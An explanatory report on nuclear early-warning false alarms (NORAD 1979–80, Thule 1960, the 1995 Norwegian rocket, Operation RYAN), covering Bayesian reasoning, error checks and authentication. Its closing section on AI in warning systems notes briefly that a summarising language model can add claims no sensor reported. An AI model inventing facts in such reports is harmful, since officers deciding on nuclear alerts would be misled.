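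To tell a real attack from a leaked test, officers need evidence that a leaked test would not produce. Suppose they telephone the sensor sites, and the sites would report an attack in 99 of 100 real attacks but in only 1 of 1,000 leaked tests. Confirmation raises the probability of an attack from 9 to 99 per cent, and a denial lowers it to about 0.1 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why officers can learn more from one telephone call than from any amount of detail on the screen.

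### The test data of 9 November 1979

In 1979 NORAD was replacing the computers in its command post under Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, with a system called 427M. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the project several times. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. GAO had warned of serious problems, but the Air Force accepted the system in September 1979, two months before the false alert.

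NORAD was still testing 427M software while the system was handling live warnings. Its officials had seen the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but their superiors refused for lack of funds, according to a NORAD message summarised in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on the false alerts.

The documents on the NORAD false alarm do not support the common story that an operator loaded the wrong tape, though there may well have been a tape. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) repeats the story that a technician mistakenly inserted a training tape into a NORAD computer, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing the 427M computers when its output "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display".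 A State Department cable to NATO allies also blamed the mistaken transmission of part of a test tape, not an operator's error.

NORAD's own investigators never settled the cause of the false alert. After a review board had worked for four months, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported to the Air Force chief of staff that tests could not reproduce the way a device called the Message Generator Recorder had failed. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. Smith is more definite in a later official article, *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, stating that testers ran a scenario on the operational system that they should have run on an off-line backup. This explanation is plausible, but it goes beyond what the board could establish.

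The simulated attack appeared at NORAD, at Strategic Air Command, at the Pentagon's command centre and at the alternate centre in Maryland. It involved 1,400 missiles, according to headings in a later National Security Archive collection. Smith writes that the simulated launch messages appeared to come from both satellites and radars. An officer who looked only at NORAD's processed display would therefore have seen what looked like confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor.

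Direct links from the sensors exposed the error. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to the White House. Brown wrote that within 60 seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. NORAD staff began to notice the inconsistencies at about the same time.

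The radar evidence was useful so early because missiles launched from submarines near the coast, unlike land-based missiles, should have come into the radars' view within minutes.

The first precautions went ahead despite the doubts. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the President would command forces in a nuclear war, though the President was not aboard. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference.

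Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Brown told President Carter that commanders had not activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. PBS reports that launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, which is compatible with Brown's account if no order followed. But Wright contradicts Brown, writing that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown's version deserves more weight because he gave it in a secret report to the President within two weeks of the event, although he had a reason to make the incident sound contained.

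Accounts of the timing also differ by a few minutes. Brown wrote that the conference judged the threat spurious in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data flowed for three minutes and that NORAD formally assessed that there was no attack eight minutes after the data first appeared. The two figures may measure different end points. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reportedly thought the President would have three to seven minutes to decide on retaliation. Eight minutes is longer than that, and six is near the top of the range.

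Brown found the episode reassuring overall, because separate warning paths had allowed people to overrule the computer. NORAD now prohibited anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. Brown told Carter that this rule had made a recurrence impossible.

### Test data again in March 1980

Four months later, test data were treated as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) contains two memoranda about the incidents, both written on 7 March. On 5 March, staff were running simulations at a new west coast radar that had not yet entered service. The radar's computer classified one simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD, which convened a conference within about a minute.

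The next day's test involved a satellite ground station in Australia. All participants had received 72 hours' notice, warning lights in NORAD's command centre showed that a test was under way, and an open voice line connected the users. Someone in Australia then put a switch in the wrong position, and the station transmitted test data as live. One of the memoranda blames the operator in Australia, and the other blames an operator in Colorado for giving the wrong instruction.

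In both cases the data carried the wrong status, once because of software and once because of a switch. The data also came from real sensor sites, so checking which station had sent them would not have exposed the error. Those involved could recognise the mistake immediately because they knew about the test and could talk to one another. Military forces did not react to either incident.

### The altered messages of June 1980

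The faulty chip of June 1980 caused false attack warnings because of how NORAD checked its communication lines. NORAD sent messages continuously to the other command posts so that they would notice if a line failed. Hart and Goldwater explained that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of those zeros to 2s.

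In binary, zero is 0000 and two is 0010, so a single wrong bit could make any routine message report missiles. The design had the advantage of testing the lines with the same kind of message they would carry in an attack. But it also meant that a fault that might otherwise have produced obvious nonsense could produce a warning that looked valid.

A first sign came on 28 May 1980, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, supposedly detected by the radars in the far north. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody took any alert action because the display was so brief. Brown described the incident to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

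On 3 June the false figures kept changing for half an hour. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2 missiles, then 200, and six minutes later 2,020. About twelve minutes after the first indication, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. The officers reading it could easily tell that no missiles had landed.

The displays did not match because the chip altered different fields in the messages to different command posts. NORAD's own screen stayed clear because its data arrived by another route. When Strategic Air Command telephoned, NORAD could truthfully reply that it had no sign of missiles, but it could not see the messages it was sending out.

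The confusion continued after officers recognised the error. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This automatically triggered other precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of stray data. They did not answer the question, and it cannot be answered from what happened in June.

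After 3 June, engineers changed NORAD's software to detect the error if it recurred and interrupt the transmission. NORAD also ran the system in the same configuration as before, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. The fault returned at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and bomber crews again started their engines. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 17 minutes.

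Brown told Carter only that the software change had not immediately identified the error. He called the second error "similar" to the first, so the new program may have looked for too specific a pattern. The chip put 2s in random places, so a program that checks for a few known bad messages could easily miss the next one. Comparing each outgoing message with the original data would catch any alteration. NORAD later added software that made this comparison throughout message preparation.

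In the meantime, NORAD switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, and the command posts kept voice lines open to identify false displays quickly. Brown wrote that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computer system.

The chip was probably at fault. Several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as a cause, and one of the analyses concluded that the chip was responsible. In July, however, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests.

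A famous story about the 1979 alert may actually be about the one in June 1980. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official, wrote that Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the President when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive dated these calls to 9 November 1979 in its 2012 collection. But a heading in its later collection quotes Odom as having monitored the Pentagon's conference call of 3 June 1980, which took place at about the same time of night. The chip behind the June 1980 alert turned zeros into 2s, which could explain the figure of 2,200 but not 250.

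### Which checks would have worked

Officers or engineers already had some of the necessary checks in 1979 and 1980, and NORAD added others afterwards. They would have caught different failures:

| Check | Test data, November 1979 | Faulty chip, June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting data directly from the sensors | Yes, and it did | Yes, and it did |
| Comparing NORAD's messages at different command posts | Probably not; all showed an attack | Yes, and it did |
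| Testing on a separate system | Yes | Only the repeat on 6 June |
| Labelling exercise data | Yes, if the label stayed attached | No |
| Error-detecting code | No | Yes, if calculated before the fault |
| Two-action release | Only if the operator doubted the data | No; the messages went out automatically |

Direct contact with the sensors worked both times because it bypassed NORAD's computers. Before June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of an attack. Afterward, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors. By 1985, NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world as soon as a launch report arrived, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985). The March incidents suggest asking each site whether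 it is detecting anything and whether it is running a test.

Comparing the displays at different command posts revealed the chip's random errors because the displays disagreed. The same comparison would have been little help against a scenario that NORAD's computers sent to every post. This limit became more important with the backup computer, which gave all the command posts the same information. That removed a source of confusion, but matching displays were no longer evidence that NORAD's data were correct.

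NORAD built a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, away from Cheyenne Mountain, at a cost of $16 million. The centre began limited operation in September 1980. It worked like the 427M system, so engineers could develop software and test it under heavy loads without connecting it to the live warning system. GAO concluded that a false alert like that of November 1979 should not recur, since NORAD no longer tested on the live system. A separate centre cannot replace every test, because engineers eventually have to try new software with the real sensors and communication lines, and crews have to practise on the equipment they will use.

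**Labelling.** Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, which Hayes analyses, requires operators to say "exercise" three times before a simulated launch report on the voice network. Spoken labels help only if the speaker knows the data are simulated. Computer messages can carry labels too, but designers must decide how the system treats data without one. A lost label can cause a false alert if the system treats unlabelled data as live, or hide a real attack if it treats them as a test. A warning system should normally treat unlabelled data as live and prompt someone to check.

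An **error-detecting code** is a short number that the sender calculates from a message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. In a simplified decimal version, the sender divides the message by 97 and attaches the remainder. For a line-check field of 0000, the remainder is 0. If a fault later changes the field to 2020, the receiver gets a remainder of 80 and rejects the message. A change goes undetected only if it alters the number by a multiple of 97, as about one random change in 97 does.

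NORAD adopted a cyclic redundancy check, which does a similar division in binary. With a 16-bit remainder, such a check misses about one random corruption in 65,000. Hart and Goldwater also list parity checks among the completed repairs. A parity bit records whether the number of ones in a block of data is odd or even. A single parity bit for the whole field would catch a change from 0000 to 2000, which flips one bit, but not a change from 0000 to 2020, which flips two.

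When the sender calculates the code matters as much as how long the code is. If the sender calculates it after the chip has changed 0000 to 2020, the message goes out with a remainder of 80 and passes the check. The simulated attack of 1979 would also have passed, because the false data would have arrived unchanged. When a code rejects a message, the command post still does not know whether there is an attack, so it should ask for the message again or telephone.

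**Releasing a warning.** Two-action release requires an operator to confirm a warning before sending it, which prevents accidental releases. It could not prevent the false warnings of June 1980 because no operator had tried to send them. A faulty chip had turned automatic line checks into warnings after the point where an operator could have stopped them.

NORAD's other repairs dealt with that problem more directly. It removed the spaces for missile numbers from its line-check messages, which now contained only the status of the communication lines. It also added a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever it sent an active missile warning. According to GAO, NORAD's commander had to approve every warning before it went out. Staff would therefore notice any warning sent without that approval, although it might already have reached the other command posts.

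The 2011 instruction also lets theatre warning units shut down their links to stop a faulty system from sending more false reports. A shutdown also blocks real warnings until the unit restores the links or reports by voice.

### What the auditors found

In a 1981 report, GAO concluded that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 had been preventable, and attributed them to mistakes in operating procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. It did not apply that judgment to a radar that mistakes a falling rocket body for a missile, because no system can cover every exception.

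GAO also disagreed with Hart and Goldwater about how to fix the computers. The senators wanted to exempt missile warning from the purchasing rules, which they thought were so slow that they guaranteed obsolete equipment. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused either the false alerts or the delays in the 427M project. It blamed the delays on divided management and on an order to use standard military computers not designed to process data in real time. NORAD had already postponed 49 warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity. Replacing the chip and separating the tests did not solve these problems.

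By 1985 NORAD had addressed the problems that caused the false reports, but "the false events have not stopped", according to a summary of testimony to Congress in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985). The summary doesn't give their number or causes. The National Security Archive cites the nuclear-command scholar Bruce Blair, who wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. If he was right, the repairs and new procedures were better at limiting the consequences of false data than at eliminating the false data.

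GAO also found that NORAD's computers and those at other commands did not process data identically. This weakens the comparison between command posts, because officers who see different displays cannot immediately tell whether the data are false or their computers have interpreted the same data differently. The system's parts were becoming obsolete, its software was difficult to change, and modern replacements would not be ready before 1992.

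### What authentication can prove

Error-detecting codes catch accidental changes but not forgeries, because a forger can calculate the correct code for a false message. Authentication uses a secret to prevent this. In a common method, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses the key and the message to calculate a short tag, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check it. Someone without the key cannot produce a valid tag except by an extremely lucky guess, and changing even one digit of the message makes the tag invalid.

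A valid authentication tag shows that someone with the key sent the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true. If NORAD's computers had authenticated their messages in November 1979, they would have attached valid tags to the messages reporting the simulated attack.

Tags that the sensors calculated themselves would have worked better. A scenario inserted at NORAD would have lacked valid tags from the satellites and radars, so software could have rejected it. The tags would not have helped in March 1980, because the test data came from a real radar and a real ground station. A sensor can include a test label in the authenticated message so that nobody can remove it later, but this does not help if someone puts the switch in the wrong position before the message goes out, as happened in Australia.

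A recording of a genuine warning keeps its valid authentication tag, so an attacker could send it again, or a computer could replay it by mistake. To prevent this, the sender includes the time or a serial number in the authenticated message, and the receiver rejects anything too old or already received. Strategic Command's communications processor discards duplicates, checks the age of messages, and tracks and logs them.

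Authentication can also cause a missed warning. If a mistake during a key update leaves a sensor site and a command post with different keys, the command post will reject genuine reports. Officers should therefore treat a failed tag as a reason to contact the site by another route, not as proof that there is no attack.

Even perfect authentication cannot correct a sensor's error. In September 1983, the Soviet warning data came from a satellite observing the American missile fields. A valid authentication tag would have confirmed that origin, but the satellite had probably detected sunlight rather than missiles.

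## Judging an alert against the wider situation

Live, intact data from working sensors can still indicate an implausible attack. Officers therefore compare an alert with what they know from outside the warning system: how bad relations with the other country are, whether its forces have been moving, whether anyone has announced a launch, and whether an attacker would plausibly send the reported number of missiles. Petrov reasoned this way in 1983 when he doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. The check is quick and needs no extra sensors, but it works much better in quiet times than in a crisis.

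### The situation as a base rate

In Bayes' rule, most of this knowledge belongs in the base rate, or prior. For example, the joint alarm from the three sensors with a common cause has a likelihood ratio of about 9,900. If the prior is one in a million, the probability of an attack after the alarm is 1 per cent. If a crisis raises the prior to one in 1,000, the probability after the same alarm is about 91 per cent.

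| Probability before the alert | After one sensor alarms | After all three alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |

The prior has to cover the same length of time as the false-alarm rate. If each check takes a minute, a prior of one in 1,000 is extraordinarily high, because it means expecting an attack within about 17 hours. Even one in a million means expecting an attack about every two years. A week has about 10,000 minutes, so a 10 per cent chance of an attack this week is a chance of about one in 100,000 in any given minute. With that prior, the probability of an attack after the three-sensor alarm is 9 per cent. Using the weekly 10 per cent as the prior for that minute would give 99.9 per cent. An officer could easily make this mistake under pressure, because people usually think about the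 risk of war in weeks or years.

Nobody can measure the prior probability of an attack well. The research organisation RAND found that the United States does not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, and a deliberate attack is no easier to predict. Two officers who agree completely about the sensors may therefore disagree about whether an alert is probably real.

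Officers learn the size of the reported raid from the alert, so it is evidence and not part of the prior, but its weight also depends on a judgement about the attacker. Suppose half of all false alarms show five missiles or fewer. If one attack in 1,000 would begin with so few, a report that small divides the odds of an attack by 500. If one attack in ten would begin that way, perhaps with a few missiles aimed at radars or leaders, the report divides the odds by only five.

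### The Moon over Thule, October 1960

Accounts differ on why an early false alarm in Greenland was dismissed. Some credit political reasoning, but the official histories give another reason. The new missile-warning radar at Thule had begun limited operation days before the alarm. It sent out two fans of radio waves, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees, so a rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one.

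On 5 October 1960 the rising Moon set off a level-five alarm at NORAD, the highest level at the time. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Defense Command study by Ray, says the radar showed an object in its lower fan and, 20 minutes later, in its upper one. It says NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impacts. Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* gives the same reason and adds that Strategic Air Command also treated the alarm as false. The two histories may rest on the same military records, so they may not be fully independent.

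An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return. The radar had sent more pulses by then, so the computer probably measured the delay from a later pulse and placed the Moon much too close. The object also took 20 minutes to climb from one fan to the other. A missile would hardly have taken that long, since Ray puts the flight time of a Soviet intercontinental missile at 33 to 46 minutes.

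Thule did not yet have the tracking radar that was meant to reduce false alarms and help predict impact areas. Engineers afterwards filtered out echoes from the Moon. They soon had to filter out satellites and debris too, which were triggering both fans at Thule and at a second site in Alaska.

Later retellings are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes dozens of missiles approaching and NORAD at its maximum alert level, which may confuse the level of the alarm with the readiness of the forces. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII and Other Silly Cold War Shenanigans*, a NORAD officer named Slemon calls off the alert because the Soviets would not launch a massive strike on their own leader.

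Ray and Wainstein mention none of this. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, and someone at NORAD may well have pointed that out. The official accounts are too brief to rule it out. But the documented reason for dismissing the alarm came from the radar's own data, so the incident is weak evidence that a political check works.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

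On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway's foreign ministry had sent a notice to embassies in Oslo five weeks earlier. It named the rocket, listed the expected impact areas and gave a launch period of 15 January to 10 February, between 5 a.m. and noon. The exact day depended on scientific conditions.

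Russia's radar operators apparently did not expect the launch. The Jamestown Foundation reported that the launch notice was lost in the Russian bureaucracy. Alternatively, officials may have registered the notice without noticing that this rocket was much bigger than the 600 or so that Norway had launched from Andøya before. In that case, the operators could have known about a launch and still not recognised it.

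The rocket closely resembled a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile. Forden and colleagues explain that the first two stages fell away below the radars' horizon. The spent third stage then coasted into view behind the fourth, with a speed and spacing like those of a Trident and its discarded first stage. The fourth stage moved like a Trident whose second stage was burning, and the rocket dropped its nose cone at about the same height and speed as a Trident would. These similarities all came from the design of a single rocket, even though they seemed to confirm one another. The radars' resolution was too low to show the size of the rocket's stages.

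The rocket was heading north, away from Russia, which would normally rule out an attack on Moscow. But its path crossed the route that missiles would take to Moscow from the main US missile fields. A warhead exploding high above that route could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack. Russian officers already feared this scenario, so they could fit the rocket into it even though it was flying away from Russia.

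They also had evidence against that scenario. A blinding explosion makes sense only if other missiles follow, and Russia's satellites were watching the US missile fields. According to Postol, the group of nine satellites was complete in 1995, so there should have been no gap in coverage. Forden and colleagues conclude that Russian leaders almost certainly knew that no large launch was under way from those fields. But the satellites could not detect Tridents launched from the Atlantic or Pacific, which may explain why leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it neared its highest point.

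That was late to settle the question. The planned flight reached 1,383 km after nearly 12 minutes, and Postol assumes an explosion at 1,350 km in his analysis of a blinding attack. If Russian officers feared an explosion at about that height, they became sure only around the time a real weapon would have exploded.

*Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* (Wright, 2015) argues that good relations between the two countries also helped, because Russian commanders were sceptical from the start. The news that day would not have reassured an officer. A news agency wrongly announced that Russian forces had shot down an incoming combat missile (Los Angeles Times, 1995). The story shocked Norwegian authorities, according to the Oslo Nuclear Project, which has studied Norway's archives.

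### How close the danger was in 1995

Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects conflicting accounts of what happened in Moscow. President Boris Yeltsin said soon afterwards that he had used his "black" suitcase, which links the president to military commanders, for the first time. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, but Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Russian Defence Ministry research institute, saw no danger in it.

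Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote that the computers automatically activated the system all the way up to Yeltsin's briefcase, and that the alert level returned to normal within minutes. The alert reportedly did not reach the crews at missile bases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* instead describes a human decision, in which radar operators alerted a general on duty who chose to pass the warning to the highest levels.

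Podvig seems to have become more sceptical over time. Ten years after the incident, his PONARS Eurasia memo, *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, described an alarm that seems to have gone all the way up the chain of command. In 2020 he told Russia Matters that the alarm was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin. He found it plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rated the danger at three out of ten.

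Russian officials had motives to exaggerate the incident. Russia was fighting a damaging war in Chechnya, and Yeltsin may have wanted to remind the West of its nuclear power. The forces that ran the warning system were also resisting a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces, and the incident let them show that they were useful. These motives do not prove that anyone staged the scene, and officials also had reason to play down a failure.

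The sceptics have the better case for doubting that Russia might have launched. As Podvig pointed out, its system was not designed to respond to a single missile, and its standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. It is much less certain whether Yeltsin received the alarm that day, since Russia has never officially disclosed the details.

### What launch notices can do

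Advance notice of a launch makes a harmless explanation more probable. Norway's notice covered 27 mornings of seven hours each, or 189 hours. An officer who knew about it could put the chance of the large rocket flying in any one of those hours at about one in 190. If the chance of a Trident launch in the same hour was one in a million, and both would produce the same radar track, the rocket would be about 5,000 times more likely. If a crisis raised the chance of a Trident launch to one in 1,000, the rocket would be only about five times more likely, and the probability of an attack would be 16 per cent.

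A telephone call shortly before launch would be much better than a four-week window. If the officer was nearly certain that the rocket would fly within the hour, the rocket would be about 1,000 times more likely than a Trident, even in that crisis. An attacker could also read the notice and time a launch to match, so officers would still need to compare the flight path with the announced impact areas.

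In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the launch and impact areas. That agreement did not cover a Norwegian research rocket. The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, a voluntary arrangement among many countries, asks for advance notice of both space launches and ballistic missile launches. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging warning data, but they never did.

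Arrangements for giving notice of missile launches have been weaker since New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The treaty had provided another channel for notices. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would continue to give notice under the separate 1988 agreement, which did not expire with the treaty.

Launch notices can work when they reach the right people. In January 1999, Norway again told Russia about a research launch. Russian sensors detected the rocket, and a military spokesman calmly announced that its path posed no threat, the Jamestown Foundation reported. The notice probably helped, though Russian officers had also learned from the 1995 launch what a Norwegian rocket could look like.

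### Does an implausible attack mean a false alarm?

Petrov's reasoning about five missiles depends on three premises:

1. An enemy would attack only at a time and on a scale that served its purposes.
2. The reported attack would not serve any of them.
3. The warning system is more likely to produce such a report by mistake than the enemy is to launch such an attack.

If all three are true, the alert is probably false.

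Officers who assume that an enemy would attack only for a sensible purpose overlook accidental launches and launches by commanders acting without authority, either of which might involve only a few missiles. They also need to understand what the enemy considers sensible. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders worried that the United States was developing the ability to destroy their leadership in a first strike. American officials who thought such an attack absurd could easily have misjudged how their actions looked in Moscow.

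Officers can also misjudge whether the reported attack would serve a purpose, because the report may be incomplete. Five missiles in the first minute might be the start of a raid of hundreds, or the only ones the sensors had detected from a larger launch. A few more minutes of data would help show whether more missiles were following, but might not reveal any that the sensors had missed.

The claim that an alert is more likely to be a mistake than a real attack is well supported when the alert shows a small, odd-looking raid. It does little to help officers catch a false alert that shows a plausible attack. The test software of November 1979 simulated a massive Soviet attack, so an officer who dismissed only small raids would have accepted the alert as real.

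An enemy might also exploit the argument that a small attack is implausible. If officers always dismissed raids of fewer than ten missiles, the enemy could open with nine aimed at radars and command posts. Russia had to consider a similar opening in 1995, a single blinding explosion. This is a good reason not to follow a fixed rule, but it does not make it reckless to wait for more evidence. Waiting is less risky during a small raid than a large one, because a few missiles could not destroy all the submarines and other forces that a large nuclear power could use later. When an alert seems implausible, officers can demand more evidence while protecting leaders and communications.

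The argument is weakest in a crisis, when an attack seems more plausible. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's warning that if the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension, officials might have been jumpier and launched bombers or worse.

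A crisis can also make false alarms more common, for example if commanders order more exercises or lower their thresholds. If the common cause in the running example became ten times more frequent, the likelihood ratio of the three-sensor alarm would fall to about 1,000. With a prior of one in 1,000, the probability of an attack would then be about 50 per cent instead of 91 per cent. An officer who adjusts for the greater danger but not for the more frequent false alarms will overestimate the probability that the alert is real.

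Context can mislead as well as reassure. On 1 September 1983, a Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace on a night when the Soviet Union was also tracking an American reconnaissance plane. According to Chatham House, the London research institute, the two aircraft crossed paths on radar, and controllers confused one with the other. The presence of a real spy plane made the wrong identification more believable. The Soviet fighter pilot reported flashing lights, but no one on the ground was alarmed. He shot the airliner down, killing all 269 people aboard.

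One side can also treat the other's precautions as evidence of a threat. After the false alerts of June 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might detect the American precautions and start a "chain reaction". A US defence official could not promise that this would not happen. If Soviet officers had raised their forces' readiness in response, the Americans might have taken that as confirmation that the alert was real.

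### Blair's treatment of repeated warnings

In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), Bruce Blair applied Bayes' rule to a series of warnings. A commander starts with some belief about how likely an attack is and revises it after each report, including reports of no attack.

Under this method, warnings can quickly overcome scepticism. With the single sensor from the earlier example, each warning multiplies the odds of an attack by 100. If the reports are independent, a commander who starts at one in a million needs three warnings to reach 50 per cent. One who starts at one in 1,000 because of a crisis will reach 9 per cent after one warning and 91 per cent after two. The crisis therefore raises the odds as much as one and a half warnings would.

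Reports of no attack matter too. If the sensor misses one real attack in ten, two warnings in that crisis raise the probability of an attack to 89 per cent, and one report of no attack then lowers it to 45 per cent. A command centre that passes on warnings but not negative reports will therefore make its commander too confident that an attack is under way.

If one common cause can produce every warning, the likelihood ratio has a ceiling, which was 10,000 in the earlier example. In peacetime, a commander who allows for this ceiling will put the probability that the alert is genuine at no more than about 1 per cent, however many warnings arrive. In the crisis, the same ceiling allows that probability to reach 91 per cent. About one in eleven alerts at that level would still be false, and a commander who calculated correctly would be inclined to believe it.

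### RYAN and circular reporting

Governments also make mistakes about the wider situation. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, announced Operation RYAN to look for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. Headquarters gave officers stationed abroad lists of signs to watch for, including lights burning late in government buildings and blood donor drives. According to Chatham House, the officers' reports were often inflated and inaccurate, and they increased the demand for more intelligence.

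This is a form of circular reporting, in which a claim returns to its source looking like independent confirmation. Moscow suspected an attack and sent its officers a list of indicators to look for, which they then reported seeing. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, later said that officers reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe an attack was coming.

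Bayes' rule shows how badly consistent reports can mislead. If headquarters expects an officer to report a sign 90 per cent of the time when an attack is being prepared and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, each report seems to multiply the odds of an attack by nine, and ten reports seem to multiply them by about 3.5 billion. But if officers eager to satisfy headquarters would report a sign 80 per cent of the time in normal conditions, each report multiplies the odds by only 1.125, and ten multiply them by about three, even if the officers never consult each other.

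Headquarters could have reduced the problem by asking how often the same signs appeared in ordinary weeks and by requiring officers to report when they found nothing. Analysts also need to record whether people volunteered each observation or made it in answer to a request. An officer who uses the resulting reports to set the prior should not count them again as confirmation of a missile alert.

Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The argument centres on Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. In 1990 the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Its evidence included an alert of Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland. But US intelligence agencies had judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders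 did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles also rejects the alarming account, arguing that RYAN was still rudimentary in 1983.

The disagreement comes partly from treating different fears as one. Soviet leaders could have worried about a future American first strike without expecting one that week, and local commanders could have taken precautions even if the leadership did not share their alarm. Chatham House argues that the tension made the satellite warning of September 1983 more credible than it would have been at other times, but Petrov still rejected it. Even if the leaders in Moscow were fairly calm, RYAN was a poor guide to the danger, because officers who reported what headquarters wanted would have sent much the same reports whether or not an attack was coming.

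## Anomaly tests and consistent errors in AI-based detection

Soviet officers in Operation RYAN sent matching reports because headquarters had asked them all to look for the same signs. AI systems can also agree for reasons unrelated to the facts, for example because they share training data.

A warning system could use AI for three jobs. A classifier uses the signals from one sensor to determine, say, whether a hot spot is a missile plume. Fusion software combines data from several sensors into one estimate. A language model, which generates text from patterns learned from a large body of writing, can summarise sensor and intelligence reports for officers. If a classifier is wrong, another sensor may still contradict it. Fusion software can hide that contradiction, and a language model can add a claim that no sensor or agent reported.

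### What is known about AI in warning

Computers have classified warning signals for decades, but little public evidence shows how much of this work machine learning now does. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated. Austin Long, a former official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that US computers already process infrared and radar data with a high degree of automation. Such automation may follow rules that engineers wrote rather than rules learned from data.

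Other accounts say that AI is already being used but give few details. At a Federation of American Scientists meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026, participants said that AI was already part of nuclear command and communications. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with a former White House arms control official, says that AI is "starting to creep into" command and early warning. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* infers from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements that AI is entering the systems that predict launches. These accounts make some use of AI likely, but they do not establish which warning decisions it affects. Long gives a more specific example from outside missile warning: machine learning helps with the initial processing of satellite images at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

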